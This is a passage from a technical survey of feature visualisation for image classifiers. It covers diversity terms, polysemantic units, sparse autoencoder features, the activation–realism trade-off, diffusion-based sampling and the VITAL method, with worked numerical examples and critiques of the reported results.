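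Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the synthesised images preserve the information behind the original prediction. When they visualised the networks' own neurons, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for a ResNet-50 but only 0.11 for a ViT. With sparse autoencoder features instead, the ViT's accuracy rose to 0.99, while the ResNet-50's fell to 0.83. All these images had natural magnitudes, so constraining the magnitudes was not enough by itself on the ViT, where accuracy depended mostly on the choice of unit. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's more entangled features, which are harder to separate by picking out individual neurons.

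## Diversity terms and the several things a unit responds to

A readable image that strongly activates a unit can still leave out much of what the unit responds to. A "bell pepper" output, for example, has to respond to red peppers and green ones, whole or cut open, alone or in piles. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls these visibly different kinds of input the unit's facets. An optimised image usually shows only one facet, or fragments of several. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes an optional diversity term. With this term, the search produces several images at once and scores them higher if they differ.

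### Why the search returns one facet

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for the best image of a red pepper and 9.5 for the best image of a green one. The difference hardly matters for recognising peppers, but the image that maximises s(x) shows a red pepper. Gradient ascent finds only local optima, so a run that started close enough to a green pepper might end at one. Running the search from several random starting images therefore seems an obvious way to find both.

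Random restarts often lead to the same result, as Erhan and colleagues found in 2009. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a similar finding for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, every restart produced something face-like, though some images were more readable than others. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

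In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain the problem using two kinds of cell in the brain's visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, but only if the light and dark bars fall in the right places. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever the bars fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every placement of the bars, but one placement produces a slightly stronger response than the rest. When Cadena and colleagues optimised six images for this model without rewarding diversity, four ended at that placement. Optimising an image for a simple cell would produce the same kind of picture, so the picture doesn't show the main difference between the two cells.

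Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest that different parts of the same image may develop towards different facets, because nothing in the optimisation specifies which kind of pepper to produce. This would help explain the odd colours and disconnected fragments in many optimised images.

### The diversity term step by step

The 2017 method optimises a batch of images together. At each step, the program runs every image through the network and records the responses of all the channels in a layer. For each image it then computes a Gram matrix G, with one row and one column per channel:

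G(i, j) = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y.

The diagonal entry G(i, i) shows how strongly channel i responds across the whole image, and the off-diagonal entry G(i, j) shows how far channels i and j respond at the same positions. The idea comes from style transfer, where the optimiser makes the Gram matrices of two images match so that the images share a style, but the diversity term makes the matrices differ.

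The program next writes each matrix as a single list of numbers, vec(G), and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of lists. The diversity term is the negative sum of these similarities:

D = −Σ (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖), summed over all images a and b with a ≠ b.

The search maximises the images' total activation plus λD, where λ sets the weight of the diversity term.

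For a small example, take a layer with two channels and two positions.

| Image | Channel 1 at the two positions | Channel 2 at the two positions | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | [[4, 2], [2, 1]] |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | [[4, 0], [0, 1]] |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | [[1, 0], [0, 4]] |

The list for A is 4, 2, 2, 1 and the list for B is 4, 0, 0, 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 16 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 17. The lists have lengths 5 and √17, or about 4.12, so their similarity is 17/20.6 = 0.82. The sum for B and C is 4 + 4 = 8 and both lengths are √17, so their similarity is 8/17 = 0.47. The similarity of A and C is 0.39. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so D is about −3.4 for this batch. D would be −6 for three identical images.

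Images A and B contain the same amount of each channel's pattern and differ only in whether the two patterns occur in the same place. Images B and C differ in which pattern dominates, which counts as the larger difference in this example.

Moving an object doesn't count as a difference. If the contents of image B swap places, channel 1's responses become 0, 2 and channel 2's become 1, 0. The sums in G add the same products in a different order, so G is unchanged and the similarity between the old and new versions is 1. If position did count, the search could satisfy the diversity term by drawing the same ball in a different corner of each image, with almost no loss in the channel objective, because that objective averages over positions. A fainter copy doesn't count as a difference either, since halving every response divides G by four and leaves the cosine unchanged.

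The formula has two weaknesses. First, it sums the similarity over all pairs, so a set with duplicates can score as well as one without. Four images that form two pairs of duplicates, with zero similarity between the pairs, score −4, the same as four different images with a similarity of ⅓ between any two. Second, when the layer includes the channel being visualised, all the images share a large entry for that channel, and the search can make them less alike by activating it less in some of them. A large λ can therefore produce variety by including images that the unit responds to only weakly.

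### What the term revealed in GoogLeNet

Olah and colleagues show the effect on several GoogLeNet units. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a, the ordinary image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. These images suggest that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to those of dog fur.

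The diversity term produced four different curved patterns for unit 97 in the same layer. The differences were larger in later layers. The images for unit 9 in mixed5a showed several types of ball, and those for unit 55 in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues also report that a diversity term can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and make the images differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, a viewer might want footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls, but the term has no information about which differences matter to people. They add that a diversity term can take many forms and that they don't yet understand the benefits of each.

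These faults affect what a viewer can infer. If an image without eyes still activates unit 143 strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes. But if one image in a varied batch contains eyes, they may be there only because they make it different from the others. A feature's absence from some images is therefore better evidence than its presence in only one, provided every image's activation is high. Dataset examples can help with the remaining cases, as they did for the fur unit. Experiments are needed to test whether a varied batch helps people predict a unit's responses.

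### Using photographs to find the facets

Two earlier methods used photographs to decide in advance which facets to draw. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) worked with the class outputs of a network that ends in three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. They grouped photographs of a class by their activations in the second-to-last layer and called the groups styles. For each style, they noted which units in that layer were active, switched off the rest, and maximised the class score through the remaining units. *Feature Visualization* summarises the method differently from the 2015 paper, as optimising for the centre of each group.

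The resulting images differed in scale, angle, colour and content. Wei and colleagues also kept only parts of the 6 × 6 grid that feeds the fully connected layers, to see what a class output responds to in each region. The images for "monastery" had domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom, while those for "terrier" had dogs' heads everywhere. When they switched off a random half of the units in two layers, the choice of units affected the style more than the random starting image did. This is further evidence that restarts alone are a poor way to find facets. However, each image is optimised for a network with parts removed, so its activation in the complete network needs a separate check.

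Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune left the network intact and changed the starting image. For a class output in a variant of AlexNet, their procedure was as follows:

1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the second-to-last layer for each.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, so that similar images lie close together on a flat map.
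3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start an ordinary regularised search from that blurry average.

The "bell pepper" images included a single red pepper on white, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "movie theater" images showed rows of seats and also the outside of the building by day and by night. Some "grocery store" images showed rows of fruit, and the network gave these higher confidence scores for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store".

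The starting image contributes the general colours and layout, so some of the variety comes from the photographs rather than the network. But the search can also move away from its starting point. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from an average of two photographs from different clusters, the search usually ended at one facet or the other instead of a blend. For the "ostrich" output, starting from a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still led to an ostrich. Starting from stuffed peppers led to whole peppers. Perhaps the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers are so common in the training data that most starting points lead to them.

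For hidden units, they used the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers and increasingly different ones from the third layer onwards. In the two fully connected layers before the class outputs, the method often failed. For one unit, it produced a yellow dog whether the search started from a photocopier or a truck. Another weakness is that the researcher sets the number of clusters by hand, so the procedure returns ten even if the unit has only one facet. Olah and colleagues wrote that the approach "had limited success".

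### Searching for what a unit ignores

Cadena and colleagues were looking for invariances, meaning changes to an image that leave a unit's response almost the same. Like the 2017 method, theirs optimises a batch of images and rewards them for differing. It maximises

Σ s(xₐ) + α Σ log P(xₐ) + λ min d(xₐ, x_b),

where P is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to an image, and the last term uses the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. The distance d compares all the activations in the preceding layer, position by position. Moving a pattern therefore counts as a difference here, although it doesn't in the 2017 term.

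This diversity term uses the smallest distance between images because a high average doesn't guarantee that they are well spread out. For example, six images of stripes for a complex cell can differ in the placement of the bars, described as an angle from 0° to 360°. The average separation between pairs is 108° whether three images are at 0° and three at 180°, or all six are evenly spaced, 60° apart. The smallest separation is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second, so it favours the evenly spaced batch. The 2017 term sums over pairs, so it can tolerate duplicates.

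Cadena and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and keeping the largest one at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They picked the 90% threshold by looking at the images, but applying it to every unit limits how far activation can fall in exchange for variety.

In one early layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance between images was at least twice as large with the diversity term as without it, and up to 100 times as large for some units. The diversity term also produced clearly more varied images than random restarts did. Units in a network with the same design but random weights tolerated much less variation, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance in training. By contrast, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found no noticeable facets in the earliest layers. They studied a different network, but their search may also have missed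 such invariances because it had no term that rewarded differences.

The units ranged from texture detectors to shape detectors. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the background's colour, the grid's angle or the position of its lines. One shape detector responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its field of view and tolerated changes in size and colour, but not in position. Across the layers studied, units that tolerated shifts tended to be less tolerant of small distortions.

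ResNet-50 had hardly any texture units in its early layers, even though it was trained on the same images as VGG and classifies about as accurately. Cadena and colleagues suggest this could explain why style transfer works better with VGG. Mordvintsev and colleagues had instead suspected checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and both explanations could be partly right.

Their results also favour the neuron objective over the channel objective for studying shapes. A channel image is optimised for many positions at once, so it can't show whether a single neuron's response depends on position, and it can hide shapes. One VGG-19 neuron responded to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. When Cadena and colleagues optimised a larger image for all positions together, which is close to what a channel objective does, they got a field of slanted edges without the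 circular pattern.

A more recent method shows how strongly the facets depend on the definition of a difference. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, start with an image that strongly activates a unit. They then search for images that are as far from it as possible in a chosen layer while keeping the unit's activation close to its original value. The search needs no gradients. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best, and a trained generator turns each candidate into an image. For class outputs of ResNet-50, the changes depended on where they measured distance:

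| Where distance is measured | What mainly changed in the images |
|---|---|
| Pixels | brightness and contrast |
| A middle layer | texture |
| A late layer | pose |

When Tausani and colleagues measured distance in pixels for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, activation fell by 34% on average. This is well beyond the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed, though Tausani and colleagues call it minor. Human viewers found the standard network's images easier to recognise when distance was measured in deeper layers, but found the adversarially trained network's images harder.

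A batch of varied images therefore shows only the kinds of difference that the method rewards. The 2017 term, for example, doesn't reward changes in position, so a batch without them isn't evidence that the unit is sensitive to position.

### One varied concept or several unrelated ones?

The several kinds of ball that activate unit 9 are facets of one concept. Unit 55 responds to cats, foxes and cars, which do not seem to be facets of one concept. Olah and colleagues describe such units as "strange mixtures of ideas" and conclude that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Researchers now call such mixed units polysemantic. They are one reason why two methods can give conflicting images of the same unit.

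Images alone often can't show whether a unit is polysemantic, because apparently unrelated images may share something that a viewer overlooks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found a unit whose image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. They first thought it might detect "something underwater", since turtles, divers, whales and sharks activated it, but bells, human faces and trucks activated it too. Two methods that mark the pixels responsible for an activation gave inconclusive results. The unit might combine many concepts, or it might just detect a round outline resembling goggles.

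Another approach is to look at which inputs from the previous layer produce the unit's activation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying each input by its weight. Suppose a unit takes input from detectors for fur, wheels and windows, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A cat produces activations of 4, 0 and 0 in the three detectors, and a car produces 0, 4 and 4.

| Photograph | Contribution of fur | Contribution of wheels | Contribution of windows | Total |
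|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The totals are equal, but they come from entirely different inputs. DUNE computes these contributions for the image regions that activate a unit most and groups similar ones together, using a clustering algorithm that works out the number of groups from the data. It splits the unit into one subunit per group. In this example, one subunit would get the weights 1, 0, 0 and the other 0, 0.5, 0.5. If an input doesn't clearly belong to any group, the subunits share its weight equally. The subunits always add up to the original unit's value before the nonlinear step, so the network's output doesn't change. Each subunit is an ordinary part of the network, so it can be visualised separately.

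The contributions are more direct evidence than a set of pictures, but they don't distinguish facets of one concept from polysemanticity. The "bell pepper" output probably responds to red and green peppers through partly different inputs too. The contributions show that a unit combines several sources, and a person still has to judge whether those sources belong to one concept.

### Sparse autoencoder features

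If a single channel is the wrong thing to visualise, a direction may be a better choice. Suppose a cat raises channels 1 and 2 by 1 each, and a car raises only channel 1. Channel 1 responds equally to both, but channel 1 minus channel 2 responds only to the car. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) explains a polysemantic neuron as one that has projections onto several feature directions. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions. Unlike DUNE's subunits, they reproduce the original activations only approximately, so a clear picture of a feature may show something slightly different from what the network computes.

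Zhou and colleagues compared 100 neurons with 100 sparse autoencoder features in DINOv3, a recent vision model. They produced four images for each neuron and feature and asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept.

| | Mean score | Share scoring at least 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large, but the test was a small pilot with a single AI rater. A low score doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic, because unclear images also lower the score.

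Zhou and colleagues got several images per unit by sampling, without a diversity term. Their sampler aims to draw each image x with probability proportional to p(x) · e^(βs(x)), where p(x) is the image's probability under a trained image generator, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. In the pepper example, suppose red and green peppers are equally common and give activations of 10 and 9.5. About 38% of the samples would be green with β = 1, and fewer than 1% with β = 10. As β grows, the samples concentrate on the best image, which is what optimisation returns. Sampling at a moderate β therefore shows facets in proportion to how common they are and how strongly they activate the unit, whereas a diversity term can show a rare facet as prominently as a common one.

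Even a varied set of images near a feature's maximum activation can miss part of what the feature responds to. For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, mostly without a clear ball. At high levels, they always showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Keeping only images above 90% of the maximum would probably have produced many pictures of tennis balls and few of courts.

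Szokalski and Modrzejewski also compared ordinary channels with sparse autoencoder features in Stable Diffusion. The optimised images for one channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. They treat the channel as polysemantic, but all of its dataset examples were animals, so it might equally detect animals in general. The dataset examples for one sparse autoencoder feature had no object or texture in common, and someone who saw only those might have called the feature polysemantic. However, its optimised images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the dataset examples turned out to share that diagonal composition.

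Szokalski and Modrzejewski take the consistency of such images across five random seeds as a sign that the features represent single concepts. This is fairly weak evidence, because restarts often converge even when a unit has several facets. Their runs also began with images made by strengthening the same feature inside the generator, which makes similar results more likely. They acknowledge that individual features may have several facets. Their objective has no diversity term, and adding one would be a direct way to look for these facets.

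## The trade-off between activation and readability

Penalties and random transformations exclude or discourage some of the images that would activate a unit most. These restrictions can't raise the maximum possible activation, so a readable picture should activate the unit less than an unrestricted one. But gradient ascent finds only local optima, and a restricted search can end at a higher activation if the restrictions make a good optimum easier to reach. The difference in activation therefore has to be measured experimentally.

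### Measuring the cost

Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off for the class outputs of FlexiViT. They removed components from two methods. The first combines the Fourier parameterisation with Lucid's transformations, and the second, MACO, holds the strength of each frequency fixed. For each version they recorded the logit, the plausibility distance from photographs of the class, and the FID.

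For the FID (Fréchet Inception distance), a program takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the Inception v3 activations for the photographs and for the synthesised images, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single activation with standard deviation σ, this is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If the photographs have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the synthesised images have 5 and 1, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Identical sets score 0.

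| Version | Logit | FID | Plausibility distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, with transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.7 |
| MACO, without transparency | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| MACO, also without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| MACO, also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |

Removing the transformations from the Fourier recipe nearly quadrupled the logit. If the other classes' logits stayed the same, this would multiply the odds of the target class by almost 10,000. But it also moved the images further from photographs, raising FID by 21% and the plausibility distance by 9%. Removing the random crops and added noise from MACO likewise more than doubled the logit and increased both distances.

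However, the trade-off holds only within a recipe, not between recipes. The complete version of MACO beats the Fourier recipe with transformations on all three measures.

In the last row, only MACO's fixed magnitudes remain, and the scores are close to those of the Fourier method without transformations, so fixing the magnitudes did little by itself. It seems to help when combined with crops. Görgün and colleagues later gave the Fourier method the same crops and noise as MACO, and used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class shown. For ResNet-50, CLIP identified 13% of MACO's images and 7% of the Fourier images. On four other networks, MACO's share was 1.7 to 2.6 times the Fourier method's.

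MACO reaches a lower logit when it uses crops, but greater realism may not account for all of the drop. If Fel and colleagues recorded the logit for the whole image, part of the drop may come from the mismatch between that image and the enlarged crops used during the search.

### The regulariser as an assumed distribution of images

Zhou and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of probability. A penalised search maximises s(x) − λR(x). Now define a probability density

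π(x) = exp(s(x) − λR(x)) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability 1. The exponential function always increases, so the image that maximises s − λR is also the most probable image under π.

The density π is a product of two factors, exp(s) and exp(−λR). The first is larger for images that activate the unit more strongly. The second acts as an assumed distribution of images, in which images with larger penalties are less likely. On this reading, plain activation maximisation, which has no penalty, assumes that every permitted arrangement of pixels is equally likely, although nearly all of them look like noise. MACO gives zero probability to any image without the prescribed Fourier magnitudes. Using Fourier coordinates doesn't change π, because it doesn't alter the objective.

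The assumed distribution can be very unlike photographs. Take the squared form of total variation on a row of pixels, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The factor

exp(−λ Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²)

treats the differences between neighbours as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(2λ). With λ = 2, the standard deviation is 0.5. In a row drawn from this distribution, the brightness wanders up and down at random and forms no objects. An optimised picture combines the unit's preferences with this assumption, and a viewer can't separate the two by looking. Zhou and colleagues give the excessive smoothness of pictures made with total variation as an example.

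### Why the most probable image can be untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet a real run will almost certainly contain about 60 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more such sequences.

The most probable image is also unlike a typical one. Under the total variation example, the most probable row of pixels is completely flat, but a random draw of 224 pixels has squared differences that add up to about 56. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for a normal distribution in d dimensions with variance 1 in each. The density is highest at the centre, but random draws lie about √d from it. The probability that a draw falls within half that distance of the centre is at most exp(−9d/64). For an image with 155,000 colour values, √d is about 394 and the probability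 is below 1 in 10^9,000. Small optimiser errors don't make the output typical, because they leave it near the peak.

How useful an optimised image is depends on its purpose. It may identify a pattern that excites a unit while giving a poor idea of the images that usually do so, and it cannot show how varied those images are. Similarly, the most likely sequence of flips from a coin biased towards heads is all heads, which shows which side the coin favours but not how often it lands tails. If images have probability proportional to exp(s − λR), where s is the activation and λR is the weighted regularisation penalty, multiplying s − λR by 10 makes the distribution much narrower but leaves its peak, the optimised image, unchanged.

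### Staying close to natural images

Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a distribution of images, q, instead of one image. They require its mean activation, E_q[s], to be at least m. Among the distributions that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the natural image distribution p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and otherwise positive. (For continuous images, the sum becomes an integral.) If m is above the mean activation for natural images, the solution is the distribution behind their sampler,

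q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) again makes the total probability 1, and β is set so that the mean activation is exactly m.

To see why, take any distribution q that meets the condition. Substituting the formula for q_β into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[s] + log Z(β).

The left side can't be negative, and E_q[s] is at least m, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β).

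For q_β itself, the left side of the first equation is zero and the mean activation is m, so the divergence of q_β from p equals this lower limit.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for images without fur, 2 for images with some fur and 4 for close-ups of fur. We want a mean activation of 2.

| Distribution | No fur | Some fur | Close-up | Mean activation | Divergence from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
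| Photographs | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Only images with some fur | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 | 2.41 |
| Half without fur, half close-ups | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2 | 1.66 |
| q_β, with β = 1.12 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 2 | 1.27 |

The method in the last row raises the share of both kinds of furry image without excluding anything. Raising β increases the mean activation but moves the distribution further from photographs, so β explicitly controls the trade-off between activation and realism.

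To draw images from q_β, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The model approximates p. At each step, it estimates the finished image, and the program slightly changes the current noisy image in the direction that makes the estimate activate the unit more. This only approximates q_β, because the exact correction at each step would require a probability ratio that is generally impossible to compute. The method needs no extra training for a new unit. It took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO on the same graphics processor.

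### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared diffusion sampling with MACO on 100 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3. They adjusted both methods to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.20 for diffusion sampling and 16.51 for MACO. Raters saw four images per feature without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and scored the clarity of the shared concept from 1 to 4.

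| Rater | MACO | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 3.09 |

The paper gives average human scores of 1.92 for MACO and 2.92 for diffusion sampling. These match the averages for the first three people only, and the averages for all four are 2.02 and 2.88. All six raters preferred diffusion sampling, but most of the gap in the human scores comes from the third person. The other three people scored diffusion sampling only 0.3 points higher on average.

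It is also somewhat unclear which method served as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues expand the name MACO as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and say it optimises pixels directly, whereas Fel and colleagues' method optimises phases and fixes the magnitudes. If Zhou and colleagues' description of the baseline is accurate, the test provides little evidence about fixed magnitudes.

At similar activations, diffusion sampling gave somewhat clearer pictures, so a better model of natural images can improve readability with almost no loss of activation. The trade-off remains within diffusion sampling. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths and used KID, a metric similar in purpose to FID, to measure how far each set had moved from the generator's ordinary output.

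| Mean activation | KID |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (no guidance) | 0.32 |
| 6.17 | 29.7 |
| 10.28 | 49.5 |
| 16.17 | 64.7 |

### What a learned prior can add

The ratings measure whether four images clearly share a concept, not whether the feature responds to that concept. Any trained generator can supply content of its own, so the images may share a concept that the feature does not respond to.

Earlier methods with learned priors used a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image, and searched for the z that maximises s(G(z)). The result looks realistic whatever the unit prefers. Fel and colleagues left these methods out of their benchmark because such methods would inevitably score well on FID. They also argue that nobody can separate the generator's contribution from the studied network's. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*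 gives the example of a face-shaped picture, which might reflect a generator trained on faces rather than a preference for faces.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator matters by replacing theirs with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the results.

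A more worrying result comes from a separate experiment, in which the diffusion model was guided towards both a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark under water. Strengthening the prompt changed the pictures' content markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore activate a feature almost equally, and something other than the feature can determine which of them appears, so a high activation doesn't guarantee that a picture's content comes from the feature.

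A good model of natural images can also hide what a unit responds to most strongly. Suppose a unit has an activation of 30 for an unnatural fine pattern and 16 for photographs of stripes. With β = 1, the formula for q_β multiplies the pattern's probability relative to the photographs by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. If the photographs are a billion times as common as the pattern, the sampler will still produce more than 800 of them for every image of the pattern. A viewer would conclude that the unit detects stripes and would probably never see the pattern. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking results while missing "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". The experiments on non-robust features suggest that such evidence exists in standard classifiers.

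### Matching real images instead of maximising

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a class output, it uses 50 random training photographs of the class as references. For a hidden unit, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It runs the references through the network, sorts each channel's activations from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted lists across the references.

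At each step, the program sorts the synthesised image's activations in the same way and compares values of equal rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference images give sorted activations of 0, 0, 1, 5 and 0, 1, 1, 3. The averages at each rank are 0, 0.5, 1 and 4.

| Position in the synthesised image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Rank, from lowest | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
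| Target | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

The loss is the average squared difference from the targets, here about 9.1. A gradient step that reduces it tends to lower all four activations and leave one position clearly the strongest. A channel objective would have raised all four, which is how repeated patterns arise. Sorting discards positions, so the loss doesn't directly specify where anything should be. This may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated layouts such as ambulances.

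For hidden units, matching activations would also copy irrelevant surroundings, such as the grass that may often appear in photographs that activate a detector for animal faces. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit, and matches the products. It estimates the contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation backwards through the network. For hidden units, it also uses weak total variation and L2 penalties.

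Görgün and colleagues synthesised three images for every ImageNet class. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | FID | CLIP identifies the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69% |
| Fourier | 21% | 422 | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 361 | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 67% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method for class outputs, raises the class score and also matches statistics of the network's activations across a batch of images. Its FID is better than VITAL's, but it depends on optimising many images together. When it optimised one image at a time instead of 64, its FID rose to 124 and CLIP identified only 5% of its pictures. FID is a partly circular test here, because Görgün and colleagues computed it from ResNet-50's own activations, which VITAL is designed to match. Using those activations also means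 that these values aren't comparable with those for FlexiViT. The CLIP results are better evidence that the pictures are recognisable, because CLIP wasn't used to make them.

A study with 58 people had three parts. In the first, participants rated how well pictures matched ten class names, and VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods. In the second, they compared pictures of ten hidden units with image patches that strongly activated those units. VITAL again did better than MACO, but this comparison favours VITAL because it builds its pictures from such patches.

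In the final part, participants described nine pictures in their own words, and a text model measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion. At the fifth percentile, VITAL's descriptions still scored close to 0.5, against about 0.25 for the others. This is the most convincing part of the study, because participants had no label or photograph to suggest the answer.

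In a smaller study, 42 people judged which of two partly covered images would activate a unit more. For nine hidden units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL visualisations, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier. Görgün and colleagues report no group that answered without visualisations, so it is unknown how much the visualisations helped.

### How far VITAL depends on its reference images

VITAL's pictures are readable partly because their content comes from photographs. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by mixing images from other classes into the reference set.

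| Images from other classes | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP identifies the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47% |

Görgün and colleagues emphasise that the pictures stayed more stable than those of earlier methods. But ResNet-50 still assigned the pictures to the intended class as they became harder to identify, so unsuitable references can change a picture without changing the predicted class. Like dataset examples, the method also can't reveal a preference for features that are absent from the references.

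Relevance estimates reduce this problem but make the images somewhat harder to read. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, VITAL without relevance drew the whole mushroom. With relevance, it drew mainly the cap, which suggests that the classifier largely ignores the stem. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise but includes parts that the class output may not use. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, and they used the version without relevance for their main class results.

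VITAL's images can activate a unit at least as strongly as images from a search that tries to maximise activation. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images for 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Their AUC score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen synthesised image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from those 50. The score was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier images and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's higher score may again be due to the crops.

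### Choosing among several runs

Higher activation also doesn't reliably mean a more readable picture when the recipe stays the same. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the clearest picture for the face region did not have the highest activation. The authors judged clarity by eye, from only five runs, but the finding agrees with the other results. Beyond a certain point, higher activation may come from fine texture that adds nothing recognisable.

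The same paper's comparison of colour and greyscale images supports this. The colour image for the face region reached a predicted activation of 0.343, but a pink and teal texture covered the face. The greyscale image was clearer, without the texture, and its predicted activation was only about 1% lower, at 0.339. Both were far above the 0.080 for an ordinary photograph of a face, though the comparison used only one photograph.

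The paper recommends inspecting several runs and choosing a representative picture by eye, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This helps with presentation but can bias the conclusion, because someone who expects a region to respond to faces will tend to choose the most face-like result, which then looks like confirmation. Showing every run with its activation lets readers judge how typical the chosen picture is.

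## Why the two approaches can disagree about the same unit

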